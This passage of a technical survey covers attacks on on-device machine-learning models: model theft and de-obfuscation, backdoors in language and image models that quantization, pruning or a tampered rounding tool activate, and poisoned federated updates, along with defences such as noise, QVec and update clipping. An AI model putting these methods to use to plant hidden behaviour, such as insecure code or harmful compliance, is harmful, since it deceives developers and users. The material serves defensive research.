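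An attacker could repackage the app with the altered model and persuade people to install it. The attacker doesn't have the developer's signing key, so Android won't accept the repackaged app as an update to the real one. This makes the attack most useful in unofficial app stores. Huang and colleagues consider repackaging attacks impractical and detectable once the real app is on users' phones.

Malware could alter the model on the device, but Android normally prevents one app from accessing another's private files. An attacker whose malware gets past this barrier can usually profit more from doing something else.

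A poisoned update is more dangerous because the developer's own system distributes it. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no models, which implies that the apps download their models after installation. Someone who took over the download server could replace the model without releasing a new version of the app. Federated training creates another way to change the model without a new release.

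An attacker who alters only their own copy of a model can still benefit if someone else relies on its output. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. They also found more than 100 banking and loan apps that used models on the phone. If a lender relies on the phone's result, a fraudster could alter the model on their own phone to accept a photograph. A federated learning server faces a similar risk when it accepts an update that it can't recompute.

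A stolen copy also helps an attacker prepare inputs that fool other people's unaltered models. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so someone who found a weakness in it could try the same attack on all of them. For language models, the equivalent would be text that reliably makes a widely used model misbehave.

### Protections and their costs

With ordinary encryption, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds, so decryption time doesn't explain why so many developers leave small models exposed. When Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies about leaked models, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they lacked a practical way to protect them.

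Obfuscation tries to make a model hard to understand or reuse even after someone has copied it. Other schemes make the model work only inside the right app or keep a few essential values in protected hardware. Huang and colleagues collect these results:

| Protection | Method | Reported effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the model's names, structure and parameters | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 1% more running time, 20% more memory and 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes of extra app size |
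| DynaMO | Transforms weights so that they are correct only when paired operations run together | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard | Ties the model to one app with a key and checks the file for changes | Stolen or altered models stop working | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer, and automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | Keeps the secrets for 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | Accuracy without the secrets falls to 10% | Secure storage, and extra work to restore the weights |

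All of these schemes must still let the legitimate app compute the right answer, so an attacker who watches that computation may be able to undo the disguise. The DynaMO paper reports that ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to this kind of observation.

For language models, researchers often combine obfuscation with a trusted execution environment. The protected processor is too slow to do all the arithmetic, so it disguises the weight matrices and sends them to an ordinary graphics processor. It then corrects the results when they come back. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the matrix disguises in seven published schemes are special cases of one formula:

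W′ = (W + S + L) × D × P

W is the secret weight matrix. S changes a few of its entries, and L adds a low-rank matrix, as a LoRA adapter does. D rescales the columns, and P shuffles them.

This disguise fails when the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Suppose a column of the secret matrix is (3, 4) and the corresponding column in the public model is (3.1, 3.9). Their cosine similarity is 0.9996. Scaling the secret column by 2 gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction, so the similarity doesn't change. An attacker can use such similarities to match the shuffled columns to the public ones. S leaves most entries unchanged and L affects only a few dimensions, so the attacker can remove most of the remaining disguise by comparing several disguised versions.

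Zhou and colleagues tested this attack in September 2026 on a BERT language model, an image model and two Qwen2.5 language models, the larger with about 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker also had training data, up to 1% of the original amount. The disguises gave almost no protection in these tests. Stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 91% when the attacker had the undisguised weights and 62.5% when the attacker started from the public model alone.

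The same team proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together, and the attack's average accuracy then fell to 62.2%. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim the new scheme is secure in general.

Running the whole language model inside a trusted execution environment avoids exposing disguised weights but takes a lot of protected memory. Llama-3-8B needs about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and even well-equipped phones have no more than 24 gigabytes of memory in total. Reserving that memory permanently would leave less for other apps. A simple design that allocates the memory and loads the model only when needed can delay the first word of output by up to 11.6 seconds.

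In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reduced this delay on Arm TrustZone, the trusted environment in many phone processors. A model uses its layers in the same order each time, so their system loads and decrypts later layers while it computes the earlier ones. It also lets the protected environment temporarily use the phone's AI accelerator through a small driver of about 1,000 lines of code. The first token arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later than in an unprotected version with the same staged loading, and the following tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The tests ran on a development board, not a phone, but they included a model with 3 billion parameters, the size of Apple's smaller on-device model.

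Many products can accept that overhead. Protecting only the private adapter and the most sensitive layers might reduce it. Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, tried this with a four-layer version of LLaMA-2 on a desktop computer. It took 2.06 times as long as running everything on the graphics processor, so protecting part of a model doesn't necessarily add less overhead than TZ-LLM's approach.

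Most of these protections aim to keep the model secret rather than to ensure that nobody has altered it. Huang and colleagues classify obfuscation, trusted execution and watermarking as defences against theft. Only MMGuard also addresses backdoors and altered weights, although a few trusted-execution designs include integrity checks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers they reviewed concern theft, but half of the proposed defences address it.

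Keeping a model secret makes some tampering harder, because an attacker who can't read the model has trouble planning a precise change. But a trusted execution environment will still run a model that already had a backdoor when the developer encrypted it. A digital signature can detect changes made after release, and it works well on an honest user's phone with an intact operating system. However, attackers can remove the signature check and the app's other defences on their own phones.

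### When the phone also trains the model

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues concluded that research on phone-based AI had dealt only with read-only models used for inference, and that the security of on-device training remained unexplored. Training exposes gradients, parameter updates and personal data while the app runs. Nayan and colleagues listed model extraction from apps that use federated learning as an open problem in 2024. Tsiatsikas and colleagues excluded federated training from their review, and the September 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues targets only inference. Researchers have studied poisoned federated updates extensively, but mostly with simulated clients rather than the training code in shipped apps.

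Training on the phone would weaken some protections that work for a fixed model. A phone can check a frozen base model against a signed fingerprint before every run, but it can't do this for an adapter after local training, because legitimate training also changes the adapter. Training inside a trusted execution environment would also take more protected memory than inference, because it has to store gradients and intermediate results.

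Training on the phone would also save an attacker some work. Tools such as REOM and TYPHON have to rebuild a writable model from a read-only file, whereas a training app already contains code to change the parameters and upload the update. The server would need some way to reject altered updates, such as requiring evidence from the phone's hardware that the genuine training program produced them.

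## Experiments in which compression activates hidden behaviour

A model can behave well at full precision and badly after compression, and a digital signature on the file won't reveal the hidden behaviour. Researchers have built such models since at least 2021, and have used quantization, pruning and low-rank compression to activate that behaviour. In most of these attacks, the attacker is a supplier who controls the whole model before compression. In one experiment, which used an image model, the attacker planted the behaviour through federated updates.

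### How rounding hides a change

If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. An attacker can therefore change a weight from 0.24 to 0.16, which alters the full-precision model but not the quantized one.

One such change has very little effect, but changes to a great many weights can add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies 100 inputs by 100 weights, adds up the results, and gives the attacker's answer if the total exceeds 18. The attacker sets every weight to 0.16. When the trigger is present, every input is 1, so the total at full precision is 16, which is below the threshold. Quantization changes every weight to 0.2, which raises the total to 20, and the network gives the attacker's answer. An ordinary input with fifty values of 1 and fifty of −1 gives a total of 0 both before and after quantization. In practice, attackers use training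 to find much subtler combinations of weights.

The quantization step limits how far the attacker can change each weight without changing its quantized value. In a group whose largest weight is 0.7, the step shrinks from 0.1 at 4 bits to 0.7 / 127, or about 0.0055, at 8 bits, so the attacker can change each weight only about one-eighteenth as much.

### Image classifiers

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image classifiers with a loss in two parts. For a backdoor, it is roughly

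loss = E(full-precision model, correct answers) + λ × E(quantized model, attacker's answers)

where E is the model's error and λ sets the importance of the second part. The first part covers ordinary images and images with the trigger, so the full-precision model learns to ignore the trigger. The second part covers triggered images only, with one term for each bit width the attacker wants to target. To ruin the model's accuracy instead, the attacker replaces the second part with one that pushes the quantized model's error up to a chosen high value. Hong and colleagues adapted quantization-aware training, which normally keeps the two versions alike, to drive them apart.

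The attacks were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the harder Tiny ImageNet. One attacked ResNet18 model was 93.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 at full precision, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, at every width from 8 bits down to 4. An untampered ResNet18 was 93.6% accurate at 8 bits and 84.7% accurate at 4.

The backdoor's trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate for ResNet18 was 11.3% at full precision, 99.2% at 8 bits and 100% at 4 bits. About 10% of the test images belong to the target class anyway, so 11.3% means the trigger had almost no effect. For VGG16, another image model, the success rate was only 30.8% at 8 bits but 96.2% at 4 bits. Overall accuracy did little to reveal the backdoor, since the backdoored ResNet18 still classified 91.4% of ordinary images correctly at 8 bits.

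The attacker has to guess how the developer will quantize. Some methods use one scale for a whole layer, and others use a separate scale for each channel. When Hong and colleagues trained the accuracy attack on ResNet18 for whole-layer scales, it had no effect at 8 bits if the developer used per-channel scales. An attack trained for per-channel scales usually worked with both kinds of scale, and per-channel scales are the default in the common tools.

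Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, used the standard 8-bit conversion in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two toolkits for putting models on phones. They found that training the full-precision and quantized versions together, as Hong and colleagues do, gave unstable results. They instead trained an ordinary backdoor into the model, then retrained the full-precision version to remove it while keeping the quantized version unchanged. After conversion, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on three image architectures. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit wouldn't stop the attack, because the weakness is inherent in quantizing a trained model.

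### Language models of about the size that phones run

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-step idea to language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. The attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave, then works out the range of values each weight can take and still round to the same result. Next, the attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again, returning any weight that leaves its range to the nearest edge. The largest weight in each group stays frozen because it sets the scale of the quantization grid. The repaired model is certain to quantize to the misbehaving one, provided the user picks a method the attacker planned for. One model can cover several methods if each weight stays within the ranges for all of them.

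These attacks need no trigger in the input, because quantization activates the hidden behaviour. In separate tests, quantized models wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests or worked the word "McDonald's" into their answers. At full precision, the tampered model can look safer than the original. Phi-2 wrote secure code in 78.2% of test cases before tampering and 98% afterwards, but in only 18.5% once the tampered model was quantized to 8 bits. Tampering lowered its full-precision scores on general knowledge and programming by only a few points. Phi-3-mini had been through safety training, but a quantized version of the tampered model still mentioned McDonald's in up to 72.3% of its answers.

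The limits on each weight add little training time. For StarCoder-1b, a programming model, the repair step took 84 minutes with the limits and 66 minutes without them.

GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal hardware, was harder to attack. Its most widely used quantization methods search for the scale that best fits each small block of weights, so moving one weight can shift the rounding boundaries for its neighbours. This makes it impractical to calculate the exact range in which each weight can move without changing its quantized value. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used approximate ranges instead, letting each weight move only between its current value and its quantized value. A weight of 0.17 that is quantized to 0.2 could move up towards 0.2 but not down. On simpler formats, where they could calculate both, the approximate ranges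 were about a third to a quarter as wide as the exact ones. The approximate ranges were still wide enough to hide the behaviour.

| Year of attack | Model | Compression | Behaviour | Rate at full precision | Rate after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | StarCoder-3b | 8-bit | Insecure code | 17.4% | 97.2% |
| 2024 | Phi-2 | 4-bit (NF4) | Insecure code | 2.0% | 77.8% |
| 2024 | Gemma-2b | 4-bit (FP4) | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.7% |
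| 2024 | Gemma-2b | 4-bit (FP4) | Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2-bit GGUF | Insecure code | 0% | 80.1% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6-bit GGUF | Insecure code | 0% | 81.0% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit GGUF | Mentions McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit GGUF | Complies with harmful requests | 8.0% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked with all nine GGUF formats tested, from 2 to 6 bits, using a single tampered Llama model. The compressed model wrote insecure code in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the format. The attack worked less reliably with other quantization methods. With GPTQ, which uses sample data to reduce rounding damage, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote insecure code 57% of the time but mentioned McDonald's in only 1.1% of its answers.

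These are compressed foundation models of about the size that phones run, so the results are much more relevant here than those for image classifiers. A developer who downloads an open model and quantizes it for an app is exposed to this attack. The attacks in the table target models that someone quantizes after training has finished. Apple, however, pretrains its own models and continues to train them while simulating 2-bit rounding, which changes the weights and might erase a planted difference.

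### Pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning can activate hidden behaviour by removing the weights that cancel it. Suppose a harmful request makes a model's large weights add 5 to the score for complying, while its small weights subtract 5. The two effects cancel, so the model refuses. If pruning zeroes the small weights, the 5 points remain and the model complies.

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built this attack for language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker estimates how likely each parameter is to survive pruning, plants the behaviour in the half most likely to survive, and then hides it by training only the 1% or 5% least likely to survive. The attacker doesn't need to know which pruning method the user will choose, because different methods tend to rank the same parameters as least important. In many of the tests, pruning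 removed more than 99% of the parameters that hid the behaviour.

The test covered magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it receives. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. The tampered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of harmful requests before pruning and 92.3% after Wanda removed half of its weights. An untampered Llama complied with 16.3% after the same pruning. SparseGPT raised the tampered Llama's rate only to 36%, perhaps because its adjustments partly undo the attack, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B after SparseGPT was 86.7%.

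Quantizing the pruned model as well made little difference. In one test on Qwen, 4-bit quantization lowered compliance from 76.7% to 69.3%. A developer who combines compression methods can't rely on one to undo the damage from another.

Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, like those in a LoRA adapter. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of varying strength, and compression drops the weakest. An attacker can use those weak patterns to cancel a backdoor, as the pruning attack does with small weights, so that compressing the model activates the backdoor.

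Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, showed that low-rank compression can activate a hidden backdoor in image models. On CIFAR-10, reducing the last layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the backdoor's success rate from about 10% to between 96% and 98% on three architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, reducing the rank from 200 to 190 raised it from under 1% to about 99%.

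Their result for a language model is much weaker. In Phi-2, the backdoor worked on 45.5% of triggered questions before compression and on 86% after compression reduced the rank from 2,560 to 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 84% before compression, against 91.5% for a model with an ordinary backdoor. A developer could have found this backdoor without compressing the model, so the experiment doesn't show a dormant backdoor in a language model. Evans and Tanner's pruning test on Phi-2 had the same problem. The backdoor's success rate was 32% before pruning and 99.3% after, while accuracy dropped from 90% to 64.5%.

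### A tampered compression tool

A malicious compression tool can insert a backdoor into a clean model from an honest supplier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, QURA, in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. QURA alters only the code that rounds the weights.

Ordinary rounding turns the earlier weight of 0.337 into 0.3. QURA picks either 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which helps the backdoor more, as long as this does little harm to ordinary answers. It works layer by layer, using the small set of sample data that developers normally give compression tools. Some legitimate tools also round certain weights to the farther neighbour because this can preserve accuracy, so a single weight rounded that way isn't proof of tampering.

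At 4 bits, QURA's success rate on image models ranged from 78% to 100%, and the models' accuracy was at most 1.9 percentage points lower than with ordinary quantization. On BERT-base, a language model far smaller than those now on phones, the trigger was a short phrase at the start of the text. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six tasks and 85% of the time on the sixth.

At 8 bits, the two values a weight can be rounded to are much closer together, so choosing between them has less effect. The attack's success rate on ResNet18 dropped to 35% with CIFAR-10. With Tiny ImageNet it was 95%, but accuracy fell from 53% to 20%, which a developer would notice. The smallest version of ViT, an image model built on the same transformer design as language models, remained vulnerable at 8 bits, with a success rate above 98% and negligible loss of accuracy. BERT also remained vulnerable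 on most tasks. These results don't establish whether QURA would work as well on a model with billions of parameters.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest value, no weight should move by more than half a step. With steps of 0.1, the limit is 0.05, so the check would catch a change from 0.337 to 0.4, which is a move of 0.063. For tools that legitimately round to the farther neighbour, a developer could quantize the model again with a trusted copy of the software and compare how the two versions behave.

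### Planting the behaviour through federated updates

The attacks so far require control of the whole model or of the compression tool. A client in federated learning controls neither and can only influence the average of the clients' updates. Hong and colleagues tested whether that influence is enough for an attack.

The simulated federation had 100 clients training AlexNet, an older image model, on CIFAR-10. Each client held 500 images, drawn at random with no overlap. The attacker controlled five clients, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. The attacker knew the model and its own clients' data, but not the other clients' updates or the rule for combining updates. All clients trained honestly for the first 2,000 rounds, until the model's accuracy was stable. After that, any compromised client the server picked trained with the two-part loss and sent back the result.

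Hong and colleagues ran two attacks, each for about 350 rounds. In the backdoor attack, the success rate at 4 bits rose from 20% to 81%. The other attack aimed to reduce the model's accuracy, which fell from 44% to 26% at 4 bits. At full precision, accuracy stayed above 78% and the backdoor's success rate stayed below 20%. A server that tested only the full-precision model would have detected neither attack, and secure aggregation would have prevented it from examining the individual updates.

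Before either attack, the federated model had only 44% accuracy at 4 bits, more than 30 percentage points below its full-precision version. By comparison, an AlexNet that Hong and colleagues trained in the ordinary way lost about 10 points at 4 bits, from 83.2% to 72.9%. No sensible developer would release the 4-bit federated model, so its fall to 26% is weak evidence about attacks on usable products. The backdoor result is more informative, because general rounding damage wouldn't be expected to send four fifths of triggered images to one chosen class. Even so, a model that quantizes this badly may be easier to manipulate than one that quantizes well.

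The attacker also controlled a far larger share of clients than one could expect among phones. Five clients in 100 is 5%, which is 500 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. On average, at least one compromised client took part in about 42% of rounds, and the attacker would have sent about 175 of the 3,500 updates over 350 rounds. With a 0.01% share, the expected number would be 0.35. The honest clients' data was also unusually uniform, because each client had a random sample of the same collection.

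A malicious client would struggle to copy the more precise method used on language models, because that method depends on keeping each weight within its range, and updates from honest clients keep pushing weights across the boundaries. The two-part loss gives no guarantee about individual weights, but the attacker can apply it again to the current model whenever the server picks one of the attacker's clients. In Hong's simulation, the clients received the model at full precision. With a 4-bit copy, they would not know the exact weights and would find it harder to target the attack.

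Training only a LoRA adapter should block the simplest form of this attack, because clients can't change the weights of the frozen base. The danger would return if the developer merged the adapter into the full-precision base and quantized the result for the next release, and it might return if the developer quantized the adapter itself. All the language-model attacks in the table above rely on a supplier who can retrain the whole model, so they don't show whether a few clients could produce the same effect through an adapter.

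### Removing the behaviour

Fine-tuning all the layers on a small part of the training data removed Hong's attacks. The ResNet18 backdoor then succeeded only about 10% to 11% of the time at 8 and 4 bits, the rate expected without a backdoor. In the model that the other attack had ruined, accuracy recovered to 93.4% at 8 bits and 85.7% at 4 bits.

Retraining only the last layer did not remove the hidden behaviour. Hong and colleagues took tampered models trained on Tiny ImageNet and retrained the last layer for CIFAR-10, as a developer might when adapting a public model. With the accuracy attack, the retrained model scored about 74% at full precision and 20% to 24% after quantization. A model retrained from an untampered one still scored 71% at 4 bits. With the backdoor attack, the quantized model labelled 70% of triggered images as birds, although the attacker had chosen a different class.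 LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, so it might leave a tampered base model's hidden behaviour in place, though the last-layer test is only indirect evidence for that.

The pruning attack was more stubborn. When Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned Qwen model on general instructions, it kept complying with harmful requests. Mixing in examples of refusals brought the rate close to zero within five training steps. That remedy works only if the developer already knows what kind of misbehaviour to train against. (Other planted behaviour can also survive further training, even when it doesn't depend on compression.)

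**Random noise.** Adding a little noise to the weights before quantization changes which way some of them round. In the example with 100 weights of 0.16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 pushes about 31 of them below 0.15, so they round to 0.1 instead of 0.2. The total drops from 20 to about 17, below the threshold of 18, and the backdoor stops working.

Ma and colleagues recommend this defence against their own attack, and it also worked on language models. For Phi-2 at 8 bits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting the model's programming ability. A tenth as much noise raised the share only to 32.6%, and ten times as much destroyed that ability. In the GGUF experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, which 0.001 visibly harmed. They chose these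 levels by trial and error while measuring the attack's effect, which a developer unaware of the attack can't do.

Noise did not stop Hong's backdoor, however. With noise as large as the rounding errors, the backdoor's success rate after quantization remained about 99%. Noise did counter the accuracy attack at 8 bits, where accuracy recovered to 92%, but not at 4 bits, where it was 13%.

The difference may come from where the two kinds of training leave the weights. Ma and colleagues' method pushes the full-precision model as far from the backdoor as the ranges allow, which probably leaves many weights close to a boundary. If the 100 weights in the example were 0.17 instead of 0.16, the same noise would move only about 16 of them across the boundary, and the total of 18.4 would still set off the backdoor. Hong's two-part loss trains the quantized model's backdoor directly, often for several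 bit widths at once, so the backdoor may depend less on weights close to a boundary.

Another possible reason is that Hong's quantization also rounds the intermediate values that pass between layers, and noise in the weights doesn't stop that rounding. When Hong and colleagues used a quantization method that clips extreme intermediate values, the backdoor succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 88% with the clipping turned off. Both explanations are inferences, and the first doesn't fit the GGUF attack, because noise works against that attack even though it mostly moves weights away from boundaries.

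**Task arithmetic.** Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace random noise with a calculated correction. Task arithmetic treats the difference between two models' weights as a direction that carries some behaviour, which one can add or subtract. Here the two models are the full-precision model W and its quantized version Q(W). The defence, called QVec, moves the weights the opposite way before quantizing them:

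W′ = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

A weight of 0.16 rounds to 0.2, a difference of 0.04. With α = 1, the corrected weight is 0.12, which rounds to 0.1. If all 100 weights in the example move this way, the total after quantization is 10 and the backdoor fails. A weight of 0.19 moves only to 0.18 and still rounds to 0.2. With α = 1, the correction therefore changes how a weight rounds only if the weight is more than a quarter of a step from its quantized value.

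Yang and colleagues report that QVec brings attack success to near zero on several image models at 8 and 4 bits, and that it also suppresses the 2024 attacks on language models. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger, so it would be easy to repeat before every release of a federated model. Choosing α is harder in practice, because the published procedure takes the values that preserve accuracy and picks the one with the lowest attack success. A real defender has no examples of the attack to measure, and would have to choose on accuracy alone.

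QVec doesn't cover a tampered tool such as QURA, and it assumes that quantization always rounds predictably. It also isn't meant for backdoors that already work at full precision.

The best candidate for making pruning safer was to change the sample data that the pruning method uses to judge which weights matter. When the samples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the tampered Qwen model complied with 3.7% of harmful requests after pruning with SparseGPT, instead of 86.7%, though its general ability suffered somewhat. The same samples made almost no difference with Wanda, where compliance stayed at about 90%.

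### Finding the behaviour before release

Backdoor detectors usually inspect the full-precision model, where a compression-activated backdoor has no effect. Ma and colleagues ran four well-known detectors on their full-precision models, and all four missed the backdoor. Two of them also missed it after quantization, when it was fully active.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on quantized image models and found that the detection rate fell from an already low 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits. With five detectors and two datasets, that is a drop from two detections in ten to none, and such a small test can't establish how much worse quantization makes the detectors. At 4 bits, one detector, Neural Cleanse, still found the backdoor on a traffic-sign dataset but missed it on CIFAR-10. The backdoor was an ordinary one that worked before compression,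 and its success rate stayed above 99% at 8 bits.

Neural Cleanse did better against QURA. For each possible answer, it finds the smallest change to an image that would make the model give that answer, and it flags answers that need a suspiciously small change. It flagged the attacker's chosen answer in seven of nine image models that QURA had quantized, but in none when Chen and colleagues designed the triggers to evade it.

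A mathematical guarantee would avoid this contest between attackers and detectors. Evans and Tanner prove that compression can change a model's answer to a given input only if

margin ≤ √2 × L × size of the change in the weights

The margin is the top answer's score minus the runner-up's, and L measures how sharply the output responds to changes in the weights. For one image and a ResNet18 with a pruning-activated backdoor, the margin was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, which is below the margin, so the answer couldn't change. At 11% the right-hand side rose to 5.40, above the margin, and the guarantee no longer held, although the answer didn't change until 17%. L is an estimate, and the calculation covers only one input at a time, so a developer who doesn't know the backdoor's trigger can't run it on inputs that contain the trigger.

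The simplest precaution is to test the compressed model in the exact form that users will receive. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024, and it would expose most of the behaviour in the table above. A routine review would catch a model that mentions McDonald's in three quarters of its answers, and a security test would catch insecure code, but the tests would still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The developer of a federated model would have to repeat the tests at every release, because each recompression can round the weights differently.

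## Simulations of poisoned updates and of the rules meant to stop them

Hong's server averaged every update it received, including those from five malicious clients. A stricter aggregation rule might have stopped them, though a cleverer attacker might then have adapted to the rule. Researchers have studied such attacks and defenses since 2018, nearly always in simulations where one machine runs the server and all the clients. The models classify small images, predict words or recommend news. None is a foundation model and none was compressed, so any conclusion about compressed foundation models on phones is an extrapolation from simpler models.

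### Replacing the whole model with one update

Averaging gives a shared model some protection from any single client by diluting each client's change. In a round with ten equally weighted clients, each change is scaled to a tenth of its size. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a client can cancel this dilution by multiplying its change by ten.

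Suppose G is the current model and X is the attacker's version, which works normally except for a backdoor. The attacker sends 10 × (X − G), and the server computes

new model = G + [10 × (X − G) + the other nine updates] / 10 = X + (the other nine updates) / 10

Late in training, updates from honest devices are small and point in different directions, so they nearly cancel out, leaving almost exactly X. This attack is called model replacement.

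The factor depends on how many clients take part in each round and how far the server moves the model toward their average. In the image experiments, ten clients took part and the server moved the model a tenth of the way. In the text experiments, 100 clients took part and the server moved it the whole way. The factor is 100 in both cases.

In an image-classification test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients. The backdoor made the model classify cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. After one malicious update, the attack success rate jumped to nearly 100% and then slowly declined, while accuracy on ordinary images didn't suffer. When a client only poisoned its training data, the attack had no effect after one round.

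The text model was a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters, trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular last word, such as a brand name, when someone typed the beginning of a chosen sentence. An attacker controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, reached an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Random selection would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so one or two poisoned updates must have produced most of that success. Data poisoning needed far more clients, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many, with 400 in one place and 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) in another.

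Eight clients in 80,000 is the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical maximum for model poisoning, which makes this the most worrying result in the early literature. But the server accepted updates of any size. Scaling also worked less well in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), where multiplying poisoned updates by 5 or 10 on unevenly divided data raised attack success only slightly and made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice.

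### Limiting the length of an update

A multiplied update is much longer than an honest one, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The obvious reply is to shorten any update that exceeds a limit M:

clipped update = update / max(1, length / M)

Norm bounding, the same clipping that differential privacy uses, shrinks any update longer than a limit M to length M. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the model by a length of 3. The server averages updates from ten clients, so the attacker sends an update of length 30. If M is 1, the server shrinks that update to length 1, and it moves the average by only 0.1. The attacker would have to take part 30 times to get the full shift, even if honest clients undid none of it.

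With 1,000 clients in a round, each appearance by an attacker's phone moves the model by only 0.001, so the attacker needs 3,000 appearances. At the 0.01% ceiling, an attacker's phone appears about once every ten rounds. The shift would then take 30,000 rounds, ten times as many as Google's Japanese keyboard run.

An attacker who knows the limit on update length can do better by searching for a shorter change with the same effect. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested such an attacker on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round and one attacker in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the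 result helped. Even without a limit, the attack weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients.

Norm bounding has done less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated and extended the digit experiment. On Reddit comments with a limit of 10, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, a limit of 15 cut the success rate to about 43%, and adding noise lowered it to 35%. The limits in these tests were looser than the one that worked on digits. There is no formula for choosing a limit tight enough to constrain the attacker but not so tight that it slows learning from honest updates.

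Under secure aggregation, clients must clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip this step. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Other rules compare the clients with one another and distrust whatever stands out.

- The **median** rule takes the middle value for each parameter.
- The **trimmed mean** sorts the values for each parameter, drops the m largest and m smallest, and averages the rest. Here m is the number of attackers the server expects.
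- **Krum** compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours among the n updates, and keeps only the update with the lowest score.

Suppose four honest clients want to change a weight by 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07, and an attacker sends 0.90. With five updates and one expected attacker, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 0.03 are 0.04 and 0.01, so its score is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005. The score for 0.04 is 0.0010, and the attacker's is about 1.43. Krum picks 0.03 because it has the lowest score. The table also shows what happens if the attacker sends 0.05 instead.

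| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 0.90 | Result if the attacker sends 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Norm bounding with a limit of 0.08 | 0.046 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| Krum | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The honest updates average 0.0375, so every defence handles a poisoned update of 0.90 well. But a poisoned update of 0.05 lies within the honest range, so there is no basis for rejecting it under any of the rules. It also changes the value Krum selects from 0.03 to 0.04.

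Several attacks avoid detection by keeping malicious updates similar to honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained some of their malicious updates with a penalty for looking unusual. An attack called A Little Is Enough takes the average of the honest updates available to the attacker and adds a small shift. Min-Max makes the shift as large as it can while limiting the malicious update's distance from honest ones.

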